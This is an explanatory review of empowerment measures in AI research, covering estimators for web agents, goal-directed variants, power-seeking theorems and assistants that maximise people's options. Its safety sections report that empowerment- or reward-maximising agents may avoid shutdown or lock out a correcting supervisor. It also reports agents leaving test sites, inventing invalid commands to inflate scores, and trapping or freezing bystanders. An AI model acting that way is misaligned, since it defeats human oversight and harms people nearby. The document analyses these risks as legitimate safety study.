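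To estimate the measure, they train one network to score how well a later page fits the current page and the agent's action, and another to score how well it fits the current page alone. The average difference between the two scores estimates how many bits of information the action adds about the later page. Both networks work from embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, so two descriptions of the same situation don't count as different states. In a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with those from direct counting. When the researchers had a language model reword the grid world's descriptions, the typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 for direct counting.

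They then tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on WebArena, a set of realistic websites with tasks to complete. In three of its four domains, empowerment had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with discounted reward, which gives more credit for finishing a task in fewer steps. The fourth domain showed no clear relationship, and across all 16 combinations of model and domain the correlation was only 0.39.

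The relationship with plain task success is less clear. These are the results for three of the models on the Reddit tasks:

| Model | Tasks completed | Discounted reward | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5% | 0.015 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 0.054 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 17% | 0.032 | 0.39 |

OpenAI's o3 completed the most tasks but had the least empowerment.

The fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, did badly on the Reddit tasks but had about as much empowerment as GPT-4o mini and o3. In 40% of its runs, it left the test site and visited other websites, including the real Reddit. In a customer service test for an online shop, the smallest models had the highest empowerment. They invented invalid commands that each produced a different error message, so their actions had a measurable effect on what happened next.

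The estimates may still help people find important moments in a long record of an agent's actions. Song and colleagues changed one website so that the agent had to find a username and password and log in. The average estimate was 0.15 bits when the agent typed a valid password and −0.11 bits when it typed an invalid one. True empowerment can't be negative, so individual estimates are rough, but the difference was statistically significant, and nobody had told the program that logging in mattered.

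These results don't make empowerment a good objective for such agents. Song and colleagues measured models that were all pursuing tasks, and a capable model tends both to finish its tasks and to control where it goes. An agent trained to maximise its empowerment score could instead deliberately collect error messages or leave the site, as the weaker models did by accident. Song and colleagues warn that optimising for empowerment can encourage this kind of gaming. Their theoretical argument linking empowerment to performance also assumes that rewards are spread evenly over all states, but a customer who wants a refund cares about very few of them.

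### Adding a threshold

To estimate goal-directed empowerment from skills, a program would also have to learn each skill's value in each state, as the exact method values each action sequence. The skill policy would then maximise the classifier's score plus μ times this value, and another network could adjust μ for each state to meet its threshold.

GDE gives its options unequal probabilities, but the program could still draw skills with equal probability, because several labels can share one behaviour. In the example with four actions and a threshold of −1.5, 16 labels would be enough. Nine would map to the best action, three to each of the two middle ones, and one to the worst. This gives exactly the right probabilities and 1.62 bits.

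Reactive skills would also remove a limitation of the original method. In the lamp example, no fixed sequence of actions can meet a threshold of 0.8 points, but an agent with reactive skills can learn to light the lamp every time or leave it off every time. If it chooses to light the lamp with probability 0.8, it meets the threshold and has 0.72 bits of influence.

Errors would be harder to interpret than they are for ordinary empowerment. A skill-based estimate is normally too low if it is wrong, but a program that overestimated the value of some skills would count options that don't meet the threshold, so its estimate could be too high. A very low estimate might mean either that the task leaves the agent no choice or that the program hasn't found the alternatives.

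Nobody appears to have published a learned estimator for GDE. The nearest methods train sets of behaviours under a constraint. *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (2021) looks for diverse policies that all perform nearly as well as the best one. *Offline Diversity Maximization Under Imitation Constraints* (2023) maximises the mutual information between skills and states, with a separate multiplier for each skill, but requires the skills to resemble demonstrated behaviour instead of reaching a minimum return. Neither uses GDE's constraint, which sets a minimum for the average action-value in each state.

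Garg and colleagues' estimator may be the easiest to extend. It uses recorded transitions to learn where each skill leads, through a recursion much like the one for action-values, so the same recordings could be used to learn both if they included rewards. A sensible first test would be to run it on Catenacci Volpi and Polani's grid worlds, where its estimates can be compared with the exact algorithm's results.

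## Can a goal enter through the choice of which outcomes count?

A designer can also direct an agent's influence without using action-values, by leaving the capacity unconstrained but measuring it over only the part of the future that matters. If f(S_h) is that part of the state after h steps, the measure becomes

max over p(a₁…a_h) of I(A₁…A_h ; f(S_h) | S₀ = s).

If f keeps the whole state, this measure is ordinary empowerment. Otherwise it is less than or equal to ordinary empowerment, and in a world without noise it depends on how many different values of f(S_h) the agent can bring about.

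The restriction can reverse the order of two states. Suppose a robot looks one action ahead. In one room it can turn a dial to any of 16 settings, and in another it can slide a box to any of four places:

| Where the robot stands | Influence over the full state (bits) | Influence over the box's position (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the dial | 4 | 0 |
| Beside the box | 2 | 2 |

An agent that maximises ordinary empowerment goes to the dial, while one that maximises its influence over the box goes to the box. GDE might not produce this reversal, because the dial keeps all 4 bits if the threshold allows for the delay from turning it.

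The agent's empowerment is 2 bits when it is beside the box, wherever anybody wants the box to be, so sliding the box towards a bin counts as much as sliding it away. The choice of outcome variable specifies what the agent should influence, but ranking the results requires action-values.

A designer could use both, by maximising influence over the box subject to a threshold on action-value. If the four slides had the action-values from the earlier example (−1, −2, −2 and −3), a threshold of −1.5 would leave the robot with 1.62 bits of influence beside the box and still none beside the dial. The modified Blahut–Arimoto algorithm would only need to replace the probabilities of full states with those of box positions.

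### Three meanings of "goal"

Research on empowerment uses "goal" to mean an external task, a region of outcomes that matter, or a target the agent sets itself. For a parcel-delivery robot, the external task might be to get every parcel to its address by noon, with a reward measuring its success. The outcomes that matter might be the positions of the parcels, with no position better than another. While practising, the robot might also set itself the target of putting a parcel on a particular shelf, although nobody wants it there. GDE's threshold refers to an external task. Most of the alternatives below use one of the other two meanings, so they usually also need a reward to make the agent do anything in particular.

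### Influence over one object

In *Leveraging Empowerment to Model Tool Use in Reinforcement Learning*, Rasheed, Polani and Catenacci Volpi define object empowerment as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to the state of a single object. They tested it on the task from Rasheed's thesis, in which a gripping tool helps an agent put a can into a bin.

Empowerment can be used to rate a tool before anyone sets a task. Averaged over all states, the agent had 0.6 bits of six-step influence over the can without the gripping tool and 1.4 bits with it. In a second grid world, three-step influence was 0.23 bits with the agent's body alone, 0.28 with a broom and 0.52 with the gripping tool. One-step empowerment over the full state didn't distinguish the two tools, because moving either one changes the state whether or not the tool touches the can.

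The horizon matters even more once most outcomes no longer count. With a one-step horizon, the agent had 1 bit of influence over the can when standing next to it and none anywhere else, so across most of the grid, no move changed the score. An agent that moved to raise this score would also go to the can without fetching the tool. With a six-step horizon, the score was highest beside the tool (4.3 bits, compared with 3.6 beside the can), because the agent had time to fetch the tool and use it.

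Rasheed and colleagues then added each measure to the reward as a bonus and counted how many attempts the agent needed to learn the best solution. It needed about 37,400 without a bonus, 31,000 with a bonus for influence over the full state, and 28,800 with a bonus for influence over the can. The difference between the last two figures is smaller than the standard deviation across the ten runs with either bonus, and the two bonuses had different horizons and weights. Rasheed's thesis reports only 12,600 attempts for a full-state bonus with the same horizon and weight as the full-state bonus here. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that restricting the outcome variable speeds up learning.

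The agent still needed the reward to learn that the can belonged in the bin. Rasheed and colleagues warn that a tool with high object empowerment may not help at all with some tasks, because it may not make the states those tasks require reachable.

### Observations the agent has preferences about

The designer might not need to name the variable separately if the agent already has preferences. Active inference, a theory that began in neuroscience, represents an agent's preferences as probabilities over the observations it would like to make. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, suggest measuring empowerment only over the kinds of observation these preferences concern.

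The idea came from a problem with a standard test, the T-maze. One arm contains cheese and the other gives a shock, and an agent that enters either arm has to stay there. It can first visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. In a widely used software version, the agent also observes its own position. Its position alone reveals which action it took, so its one-step empowerment is already at the maximum before it sees the cue.

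When only food and shocks count as outcomes, the agent's influence depends on what it knows. Before it visits the cue, left and right are each equally likely to lead to cheese or a shock, so it can only choose between that gamble and getting neither, which gives it 1 bit of influence. Afterwards it can choose between cheese, a shock and neither, which gives it 1.58 bits. Wilson and colleagues obtained the same two figures in a simplified maze they built to avoid the problem, but they have not tested the general proposal.

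Under this proposal, preferences select a variable without ranking its values. An agent that liked shocks would have the same empowerment as one that liked cheese. Wilson and colleagues also consider the opposite extreme, in which preferences fully determine the agent's actions. An agent that likes cheese then always visits the cue and takes the cheese, so its "actual empowerment" is zero. A floor on action-value allows for cases in between, because it can give partial credit for options slightly worse than the best one.

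### Plans that complete tasks

A designer can restrict the channel's input as well as its output. Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, replace single actions with policies that each pursue a goal, such as fetching a key or drinking from a lake. They use no rewards. Each policy maximises the probability κ of completing its goal without breaking a constraint, such as staying out of a fire:

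κ(x) = max over a of [ f₁(x,a) + f₂(x,a) · Σ P(x′|x,a) κ(x′) ], summed over x′.

Here f₁ is the probability that the action completes the goal now without breaking a constraint, and f₂ is the probability that the goal is still open and no constraint has been broken.

For each policy, the agent also calculates where and when it is likely to finish. Combining these predictions with predictions about the rest of the world, such as how thirsty the agent will be by then, gives what Ringstrom and Schrater call a goal kernel. It lists the probability of every final state and finishing time for each starting state and choice of policy. Empowerment is then

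max over p(o₁…o_n) of I(O₁…O_n ; final state and time | s),

where o₁ to o_n are policies that the agent carries out one after another.

Planning over policies instead of single actions lets the agent look much further ahead, because one policy can cover a distance that takes many actions. Ringstrom and Schrater illustrate this with a key that opens a door in a grid world. They value the key by subtracting the agent's empowerment without it from its empowerment with it. The key had value only near the door when the agent looked three actions ahead, but across the whole grid when it looked three policies ahead. Without the key, the agent could complete only one task, so its empowerment was zero.

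The goal kernel keeps the chance of success separate from the chance of breaking a constraint, whereas an action-value can combine rewards and penalties in one number. But it doesn't express how much one completed task is worth compared with another, so an agent gets as much credit for a pointless task as for an important one. Finishing times also count as outcomes, so two policies that end in the same state at different times can add to the agent's empowerment. Ringstrom and Schrater acknowledge that the search over sequences of policies can still grow exponentially, and that their policies can be too cautious when results are uncertain.

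### Targets the agent sets itself

The input can also be a target state. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, a program draws a target g, and the agent is rewarded for getting close to it. Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that this common training method maximises a lower bound on influence:

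I(G;S) ≥ expected value of log [ q(g|s) / p(g) ].

As in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, an observer sees where the agent ended up and guesses its input, which is now the target. Suppose the observer's guess, q, is always a bell curve of fixed width centered on the final state. The logarithm of q is then a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance between the target and the final state, so the agent improves the score by reaching its targets more accurately.

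The bound depends heavily on which targets the designer allows. Suppose a robot can stop anywhere on a ten-metre track with a typical error of 10 centimetres, which is also the width of the observer's bell curve. If targets are spread evenly over the track, the bound is about 4.6 bits. If the designer spreads them over 20 metres and the robot can still reach only the first ten, the bound falls to roughly −1,200 bits, because the observer's fixed guess heavily penalises every target that is out of reach. The robot's abilities are the same in both cases.

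Choi and colleagues partly fix this by letting the program learn a separate width for each dimension. In a simulation where random forces disturbed movement in one of two directions, it learned a width of 0.37 for the undisturbed direction and 1.65 for the disturbed one. The agent therefore gained more from being accurate in the direction it could control. It learned which dimensions it could control, but it still had no information about which ones people cared about.

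*Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) goes further by learning the range of targets. The program expands a box-shaped region as long as the agent can reliably reach the states inside it. It can stack several levels of this process, using the targets of one level as the actions of the next. The horizon therefore grows exponentially with the number of levels. With four levels, a simulated four-legged robot learned to reach targets across an area of 800 by 800 units, compared with 30 by 30 in earlier work. The longest journeys took over 13 minutes.

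The paper criticizes hand-designed target spaces, but its own experiments used only positions of the robot's torso as targets. The method also needs a model of the world and works only where the reachable states fill large boxes, which rules out mazes and images.

All of these targets are practice for a later task. A robot that can reach every point in a field has a lot of influence over its position but no reason to prefer one point to another, so it learns its actual task in a second phase of training. A floor on action-value reverses this order, because the task has to be solved before anyone can set the floor.

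### Using goals to judge a model of the world

*What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent's influence over its own model rather than over the outside world. An agent that can't model everything has to choose which concepts to keep. Representational empowerment treats changes to the agent's model as the channel's input and the resulting model as its output, so it is high when the agent can reliably turn its model into many different ones.

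Many of these differences are useless because they don't change the agent's behaviour. For example, renaming a concept in eight ways produces eight different models, which counts as 3 bits of influence. Dai and colleagues therefore reduce each model to a list of the test goals the agent can achieve by planning with it. The eight renamed models all give the same list, so their influence drops to zero.

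In one experiment, 70 people investigated how the properties of some flasks affected one another, and chose how finely to measure those properties. Representational empowerment predicted their choice of detail better than ordinary empowerment or expected information did. Dai and colleagues then simulated agents on a similar task and scored how accurately they recovered the causal connections, with 1 as a perfect score. The best agents chose the level of detail by representational empowerment and their experiments by ordinary empowerment, and scored 0.70. The score fell to 0.38 when the level of detail was chosen at random, and to 0.51 when the experiments were.

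In another experiment, a language model proposed concepts for planning in two kinds of grid world. A program that kept only the concepts that made more test goals achievable succeeded in 47% and 48% of attempts in new environments, compared with 3% and 6% for one that kept every reliable concept. These figures come from three runs. The first program added up the improvements in success on the test goals and subtracted a penalty for each concept, but it didn't calculate a channel capacity.

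This simpler score counts only goals that become achievable. Capacity can also rise when a goal becomes unachievable, because either change alters the list. Neither measure ranks the test goals by importance, as action-values would.

The method also depends on having the right test goals. One new environment required the agent to put pairs of objects next to each other, but the language model had never proposed a goal involving a relation between two objects. Keeping the concept "next to" therefore didn't help with any of the test goals, and every method succeeded less than 15% of the time in that environment.

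### Who chooses the outcomes?

The main objection is that the designer puts the goal in by hand when choosing the outcome variable. If the designer measures influence over a can, they already know that the task involves the can. Empowerment was supposed to be useful before anybody knew the task, but an outcome variable chosen for one task may be useless for the next.

One reply is that choosing any sensor already means choosing which outcomes count. In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues measured an agent's influence over its sensor readings, so a robot with a camera and no microphone has no measured influence over sound. Rasheed and colleagues define object empowerment as the same quantity with a sensor that reads only the object. Using the full state still involves a choice, because somebody has to decide what the state description includes.

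This reply shows that no version of empowerment is neutral, but some choices are still narrower than others. A robot's camera is normally useful for many tasks, whereas a sensor that detects only the can is useful for very few. The narrower the outcome variable, the less the resulting behaviour supports the claim that useful skills emerge from influence alone. Ji and colleagues' simulated ant learned to kick a ball because only the ball's position counted as an outcome, so whoever chose that outcome deserves part of the credit. Ji and colleagues describe empowerment's sensitivity to the representation of the world as an open question.

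Importing a goal may be no drawback in practice. Choosing an outcome to count, such as the position of a can or, in Empowered Skills, the landing point of a ball, is easier than giving every possible position a value. But choosing the can's position as the outcome doesn't tell the agent where to put the can.

### Learning which variables the agent can control

A program might find the relevant variables without a designer choosing them. *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL* (2022) used empowerment to make a model of camera images prioritise features the agent could control. In *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) prove under what conditions an agent that learns skills by maximising its influence can ignore the features it can't control.

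The theorem applies to a state divided into three parts. For a sailing robot, the boat's position is controllable, the wind is uncontrollable but affects the boat, and the colour of the clouds is uncontrollable and affects nothing else. The theorem states that at least one set of skills with maximum influence never reacts to the clouds. The agent's actions can't change the clouds, so the clouds carry no information about which skill it chose, and reacting to them wouldn't let it move the boat to any more positions.

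Other sets of skills may do equally well and still react to the clouds. To rule these out, Bastankhah and colleagues assume that the agent prefers the policies that depend least on the state, and that its networks keep only the information needed to identify the skill. In experiments, the networks learned to ignore irrelevant inputs without being forced to. The researchers added random noise to the observations of a maze, a four-legged robot and a simulated kitchen seen through a camera. The learned representations were at least about 1,000 times more sensitive to the real state than to the noise. In all three environments, agents trained on a task with these compressed observations earned more reward than agents trained with the noisy originals.

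The networks learn two descriptions of each state, one of what the agent can do from there and one of how it could have got there. Two states can be the same in one description and different in the other. If chance decides whether a door is locked or open, the same actions lead to both states, but the agent can do more when the door is open. In a small example, forcing the two descriptions to treat the same states as identical reduced the agent's influence from 1 bit to zero.

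Ignoring irrelevant variables is easier to guarantee than keeping all the relevant ones. Bastankhah and colleagues give examples where both descriptions together miss something that matters for control. They prove that this cannot happen if the relevant part of the world is free of noise and any two of its states can be reached from a common starting point in the same fixed number of steps. Their analysis also assumes that the agent observes the whole state.

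This partly answers the objection about hand-picked variables, because an agent can learn to disregard what it can't control without being told to. But a method that keeps every controllable variable will keep both the dial and the box.

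## Is it safe for an AI to seek empowerment, for itself or for people?

An agent may be able to control things that people would rather control themselves, such as its own off switch. If its objective is influence, it has a reason to keep people away from that switch, because being turned off would reduce its empowerment to zero. AI safety researchers also worry that agents not rewarded for influence may seek it anyway, since influence helps with almost any goal.

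### Influence as a means

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that under certain conditions most goals favour keeping options open. They define the power of a state as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · average over R of [ V*(s) − R(s) ].

Here R is a randomly drawn reward function, V*(s) is the best expected return from s under that function, and γ is the discount factor. The formula leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. If it can stay there or move permanently to one other state, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such random numbers.

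In Turner and colleagues' main example, an agent can go to a shutdown state that it can never leave, to an area with one other place to stop, or to an area with two. They take any reward function and consider every way of reshuffling its rewards among the states. Whenever shutdown has the best reward, swapping its reward with that of another stopping place makes it better to avoid shutdown. For an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal for at least half of the reshuffled functions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this share to at least three-quarters, and suggests that in the video game Pac-Man, dying immediately may be optimal for only one reward function in a million.

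The theorems require a finite world and an agent that acts optimally. The futures open to the agent after one action must include a copy of the futures open after the other, with the states relabelled. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates a further condition, that the agent can't reach the same states by some third action. The shutdown result applies to agents that maximise average reward, for which temporary losses don't matter.

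The claim about "most" reward functions also counts every reshuffled function equally, whereas designers choose rewards deliberately. If a designer gives shutdown the highest reward, an optimal agent shuts down. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to extend to trained agents that aren't optimal. They have no theorem about when an agent's power-seeking takes power from others.

### Influence as an end

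An agent rewarded for influence seeks it whether or not the world has these symmetries. It also has no natural stopping point. In the example with random rewards, an agent that can choose among k places has a power of k/(k + 1). Going from 500 places to 1,000 raises its power only from 0.998 to 0.999, but it adds one bit of empowerment, as every doubling does. An agent with an ordinary task will still take more options if it gives up nothing to get them, but it soon has little reason to sacrifice anything for them.

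The two agents may also treat human supervision differently. Suppose a robot has two actions, and a supervisor unpredictably reverses one move in ten. The robot's empowerment is 0.53 bits, as in the earlier example where the world swapped left and right. If it locks the supervisor out, its empowerment rises to 1 bit. A robot that only had a task would gain from locking the supervisor out if the corrections interfered with the task, but a robot that maximises empowerment gains even if the corrections help.

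### A floor on reward is not a ceiling on influence

Goal-directed empowerment includes the task, but its definition doesn't limit how much influence the agent may have. Its threshold only limits how much action-value the agent may sacrifice in its options, so including the task may not make the agent safer. This is an inference from the definition, and nobody appears to have tested it in an experiment.

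In the example with four actions, the agent has no influence at the strictest threshold (−1) because only one action is good enough. Suppose the agent could get access to a building's equipment and then do the same job in 1,024 ways, all worth −1 and each leading to a different state. Its GDE would then be 10 bits, even at the strictest threshold. With μ at 1.10, the agent has 1.62 bits without the equipment, and the extra 8.38 bits outweigh about 5.3 points of action-value, so it would accept a sizeable delay to get access.

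Raising μ makes the agent give up less return for influence. But a very high μ turns it into an ordinary optimal agent, which may seek the equipment as a means to its goal.

Attainable utility preservation (Turner et al., 2020) limits the agent's options more directly. It gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue them, compared with doing nothing. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses, so the agent would be penalised for getting access to the equipment. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, point out that this method measures the agent's abilities, not people's. An action could therefore leave the agent's abilities unchanged and still reduce somebody else's.

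A designer could also set a maximum on the agent's empowerment. The limit would have to apply to potential empowerment, because an agent that took over the building the same way every time would have no effective empowerment. Even then, a limit in bits would ignore how much each option matters, since a switch for a lamp and a switch for a city's electricity both provide one bit.

### Maximising a person's options

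Another approach is to have the machine maximise a person's empowerment. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposed this as a substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, under which robots must protect humans, obey them and preserve themselves. The robot maintains its own empowerment, the person's empowerment, and the person's influence on the robot. Injury would reduce what the person can do, so the robot has a reason to prevent it. The robot doesn't need to understand language or human conventions, and the same principle can apply to robots with very different bodies. Salge and Polani demonstrated the idea only in small proof-of-principle scenarios.

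*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) presents a method for larger environments that rewards an assistant for a person's effective empowerment, which is the information that the person's current action carries about a later state. The assistant therefore doesn't have to guess what the person wants, as assistants usually do before they can help, and a wrong guess can make an assistant harmful. The method estimates effective empowerment much as Song and colleagues did for language models, by comparing how well a later state fits the current situation with and without the person's action.

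The method was first tried on a grid where a simulated person walks to a goal and the assistant can move obstacles. With two obstacles, it eventually did about as well as AvE, an older method that estimates a person's influence from random simulated runs. With more obstacles, it did much better, while AvE did worse than an assistant acting at random. The next test was Overcooked, a game in which two players cook together. These are the average scores with a simulated human partner:

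| Kitchen | New method | Inferring the person's reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one run, the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another. This increased the effect of its partner's action, although finishing a second pot that was almost full might have been quicker.

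The paper also proves a connection with reward. For long enough horizons,

√(the person's total effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × the person's average return,

where β describes how reliably the person chooses better actions. For a given β, quadrupling the person's empowerment therefore doubles the return that the theorem guarantees. The proof assumes that all directions of reward are equally likely and that the person can eventually reach every state. The guarantee is an average over everything the person might want, so it doesn't protect somebody with a particular goal.

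### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. Such assistants often write too much and make decisions that the programmer then has to undo. Their method, Empower, trains the models to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

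It takes an existing program, cuts it at a random point and asks a language model how likely the following text is. The training example is the longest continuation that satisfies

−log₂ (probability of the continuation) < η.

The simulated tests used η = 0.32, which keeps continuations with a probability above about 80%. The study with real programmers used η = 4, which lowers the cut-off to about 6%. The method needs no ratings from users. The training programs were a language model's solutions to 4,138 competition problems.

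In simulations with another language model as the programmer, the assistants that Ellis and colleagues trained this way led to more correct solutions than any of the alternatives. One of them more than doubled the success rate of its strongest competitor. Eighteen people then tried an Empower assistant and an untrained one limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion:

| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
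|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 14 | 4 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion (characters) | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

These results support stopping early when the next step is uncertain. They are weaker evidence that empowerment is the reason it helps, because the method measures how unpredictable the next text is, which is only an upper limit on how much a programmer's choice affects the finished code. A variable's name, for example, can be hard to predict and make no difference to what the code does. The human study didn't include a comparison with an assistant trained to make equally short suggestions, which might have shown whether the benefit came from empowerment or just from shorter suggestions.

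### Doing a job while preserving options

These assistants have no task apart from helping. A robot that also has to deliver parcels or tidy a room could combine the person's empowerment with a floor on its own performance:

maximise the person's total empowerment, subject to expected task return ≥ floor.

The floor should apply to what the robot actually does over the whole job, since GDE's thresholds allow an agent to lose a little at every step indefinitely. Suppose a robot has to clear boxes from a room and has three plans, with invented scores:

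| Plan | Task return | Person's empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack the boxes in the doorway | −4 | 1 |
| Carry them to a shelf | −5 | 3 |
| Ignore them and hold the door open | −20 | 4 |

A robot that considers only its task blocks the doorway, and one that considers only the person's options never clears the room. A robot with a floor of −6 uses the shelf.

Heitzig and Potham mention the opposite arrangement, in which the robot optimises something else but must not let people's power fall. With a minimum of 3 bits, the robot would also choose the shelf. If the shelf were full, a robot with a minimum for its task would block the doorway, while one with a minimum for the person's options would leave the boxes where they were. Setting the minimum on the person's options seems safer if a failed job does little harm. Heitzig and Potham warn that a robot may find no plan that satisfies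 such a constraint, so a designer would also have to decide what it should do in that case.

### Helping one person at another's expense

An AI that protects people's options may have to choose whose to protect. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant that helps one user while a bystander shares the same space. They count the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's effective empowerment over a whole run is lower with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random.

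They generated 400 layouts on a five-by-five grid, 100 for each kind of assistant. The user and the bystander walked to goals that moved whenever they reached them, and boxes could block their way. One version of each assistant maximised the user's empowerment and another tried to infer the user's goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander:

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
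|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants blocked the bystander's goal or built a narrow passage and stood in it. Others left the bystander trapped in a corner, because freeing the bystander did not help the user. The assistants that inferred the user's goal often froze the bystander. Yang and colleagues think this kept the bystander from getting in the way.

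Working out what the user wants therefore doesn't solve the problem, and in these tests it made the problem worse. The low rate for empowerment in the last row may not be reassuring. When that assistant estimated the user's future influence, it assumed that the bystander would move at random, which Yang and colleagues suggest gave it less reason to freeze the bystander. An assistant with a more accurate model of the bystander might behave differently.

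The obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment improved in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user earned much less reward. The assistant must also know what every bystander can do, and someone has to decide how much each person counts. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also warns that changing the sign of the objective would produce a machine that minimises a chosen person's influence.

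### Options that nobody wants

Even when only one person is involved, having more options may not help that person do what they want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple who decide to have a child. A child will limit their choice of holidays, but an assistant shouldn't try to stop them from having one.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe exactly what a person's empowerment can and can't guarantee. They consider a person who has one of N possible goals and an observer who sees only the resulting path through the states. Their argument connects these quantities, all measured from the current state s:

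| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C(g) | The probability that the person would attain goal g if they pursued it (a discount factor can reduce it for delay) |
| B | The least that the path must reveal about the goal, given those probabilities |
| I(G;ξ) | Goal revelation, the information that the path ξ provides about the person's goal G |
| I(A→ξ) | The directed information from the person's actions A to the path |
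| E | Closed-loop empowerment, the most directed information that any behaviour could produce |

They prove that

B ≤ I(G;ξ) ≤ I(A→ξ) ≤ E.

The first inequality holds because an observer can guess the person's goal from which one they attained. If people usually attain their goals, this guess is usually right, so the path must contain a lot of information about the goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also assume for this step that all goals are equally likely and that no path satisfies two of them. The second inequality holds because the goal can affect the path only through the person's actions. The third holds because empowerment is a maximum over possible behaviours, including the person's actual behaviour.

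The chain gives no guarantee in the other direction. In the first counterexample, a person has four possible goals and three time steps. One interface offers seven switches that have nothing to do with any goal. At each step the person can flip one switch or wait, which gives eight choices per step and 9 bits of empowerment over the three steps. Another interface lets the person reach any one of the four goals at any step, or never act, which gives 13 paths, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment chooses the useless switches, and adding more switches or time steps can make its preference for them arbitrarily strong.

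Goal revelation would avoid that mistake, but it can stay high even when an interface delivers the wrong results. Suppose an interface delivers either of two requested results 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that reveals nothing about the request. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If somebody rewires the interface so that each request delivers the other result, an observer who knows about the swap learns just as much about the person's goal, so goal revelation is still 0.9 bits. But the person never gets what they asked for, and B falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

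The second counterexample holds only if the person keeps making the same requests. Somebody who noticed the swap could ask for the opposite of what they wanted and again succeed 90% of the time, but changing the requests would not help somebody with the useless switches.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared empowerment with goal revelation and the guaranteed minimum, B, in the simulation of random environments described earlier. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and B 0.274. Empowerment and revelation were highest in the same state in 57.8% of environments, and revelation and B in 41.8%. These environments favoured agreement, partly because nothing was rewired. The disagreements were usually mild, since the state with the highest B had, on average, higher revelation than about 96% of the other states.

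They suggest using a related bound to monitor deployed systems:

I(G;ξ) ≥ p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Here p is the share of sessions in which people attain the goal they pursue, and q is the share that would satisfy a randomly chosen goal. If p is 80% and q is 20%, the sessions provide at least 1.2 bits of information about people's goals. This version allows goals to overlap, but it requires a record of which goal each person was pursuing. The bound is also positive when p is less than q, so an engineer would have to check p and q as well. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training a system on the bound, because the system could then learn to distort it.

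### Counting the goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham build their objective on attainment itself. Their measure of a person's power is

power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over all possible goals g.

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so reliable options count for more than unreliable ones. Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2. With that value, a person who can attain either of two goals with certainty has 1 bit of power, while a person with four goals, each attainable half the time, has 0 bits. With ζ = 1, both would have 1 bit.

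The machine's model of how people behave determines these probabilities, so the measure allows for human mistakes. An assistant that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as it could. Heitzig and Potham calculate that their assistant would instead offer about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β again describes how reliably the person chooses. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19 options. By the same formula, the person would pick the option they wanted only about 53% of the time, so many people might prefer a shorter list.

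To combine people's power, Heitzig and Potham use

total = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power), summed over people,

which gives the greatest weight to those with the least power. (Here ξ is a number that the designer chooses, not a path.) With ξ = 2, taking away one person's last bit can't be justified by any benefit to three others who have 1 bit each. This addresses the bystander problem better than a plain sum, provided that the machine counts the bystanders at all.

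The full objective also covers future power and penalises uncertainty. Heitzig and Potham analyse what a robot would do if it favoured actions that score well without always taking the best one. In one of their examples, the person gives a wrong order 10% of the time, and the robot asks for confirmation once. The robot also makes binding promises, because people can plan better when they know how it will respond. Heitzig and Potham calculated these results for small models and have yet to test the approach in large environments with real people.

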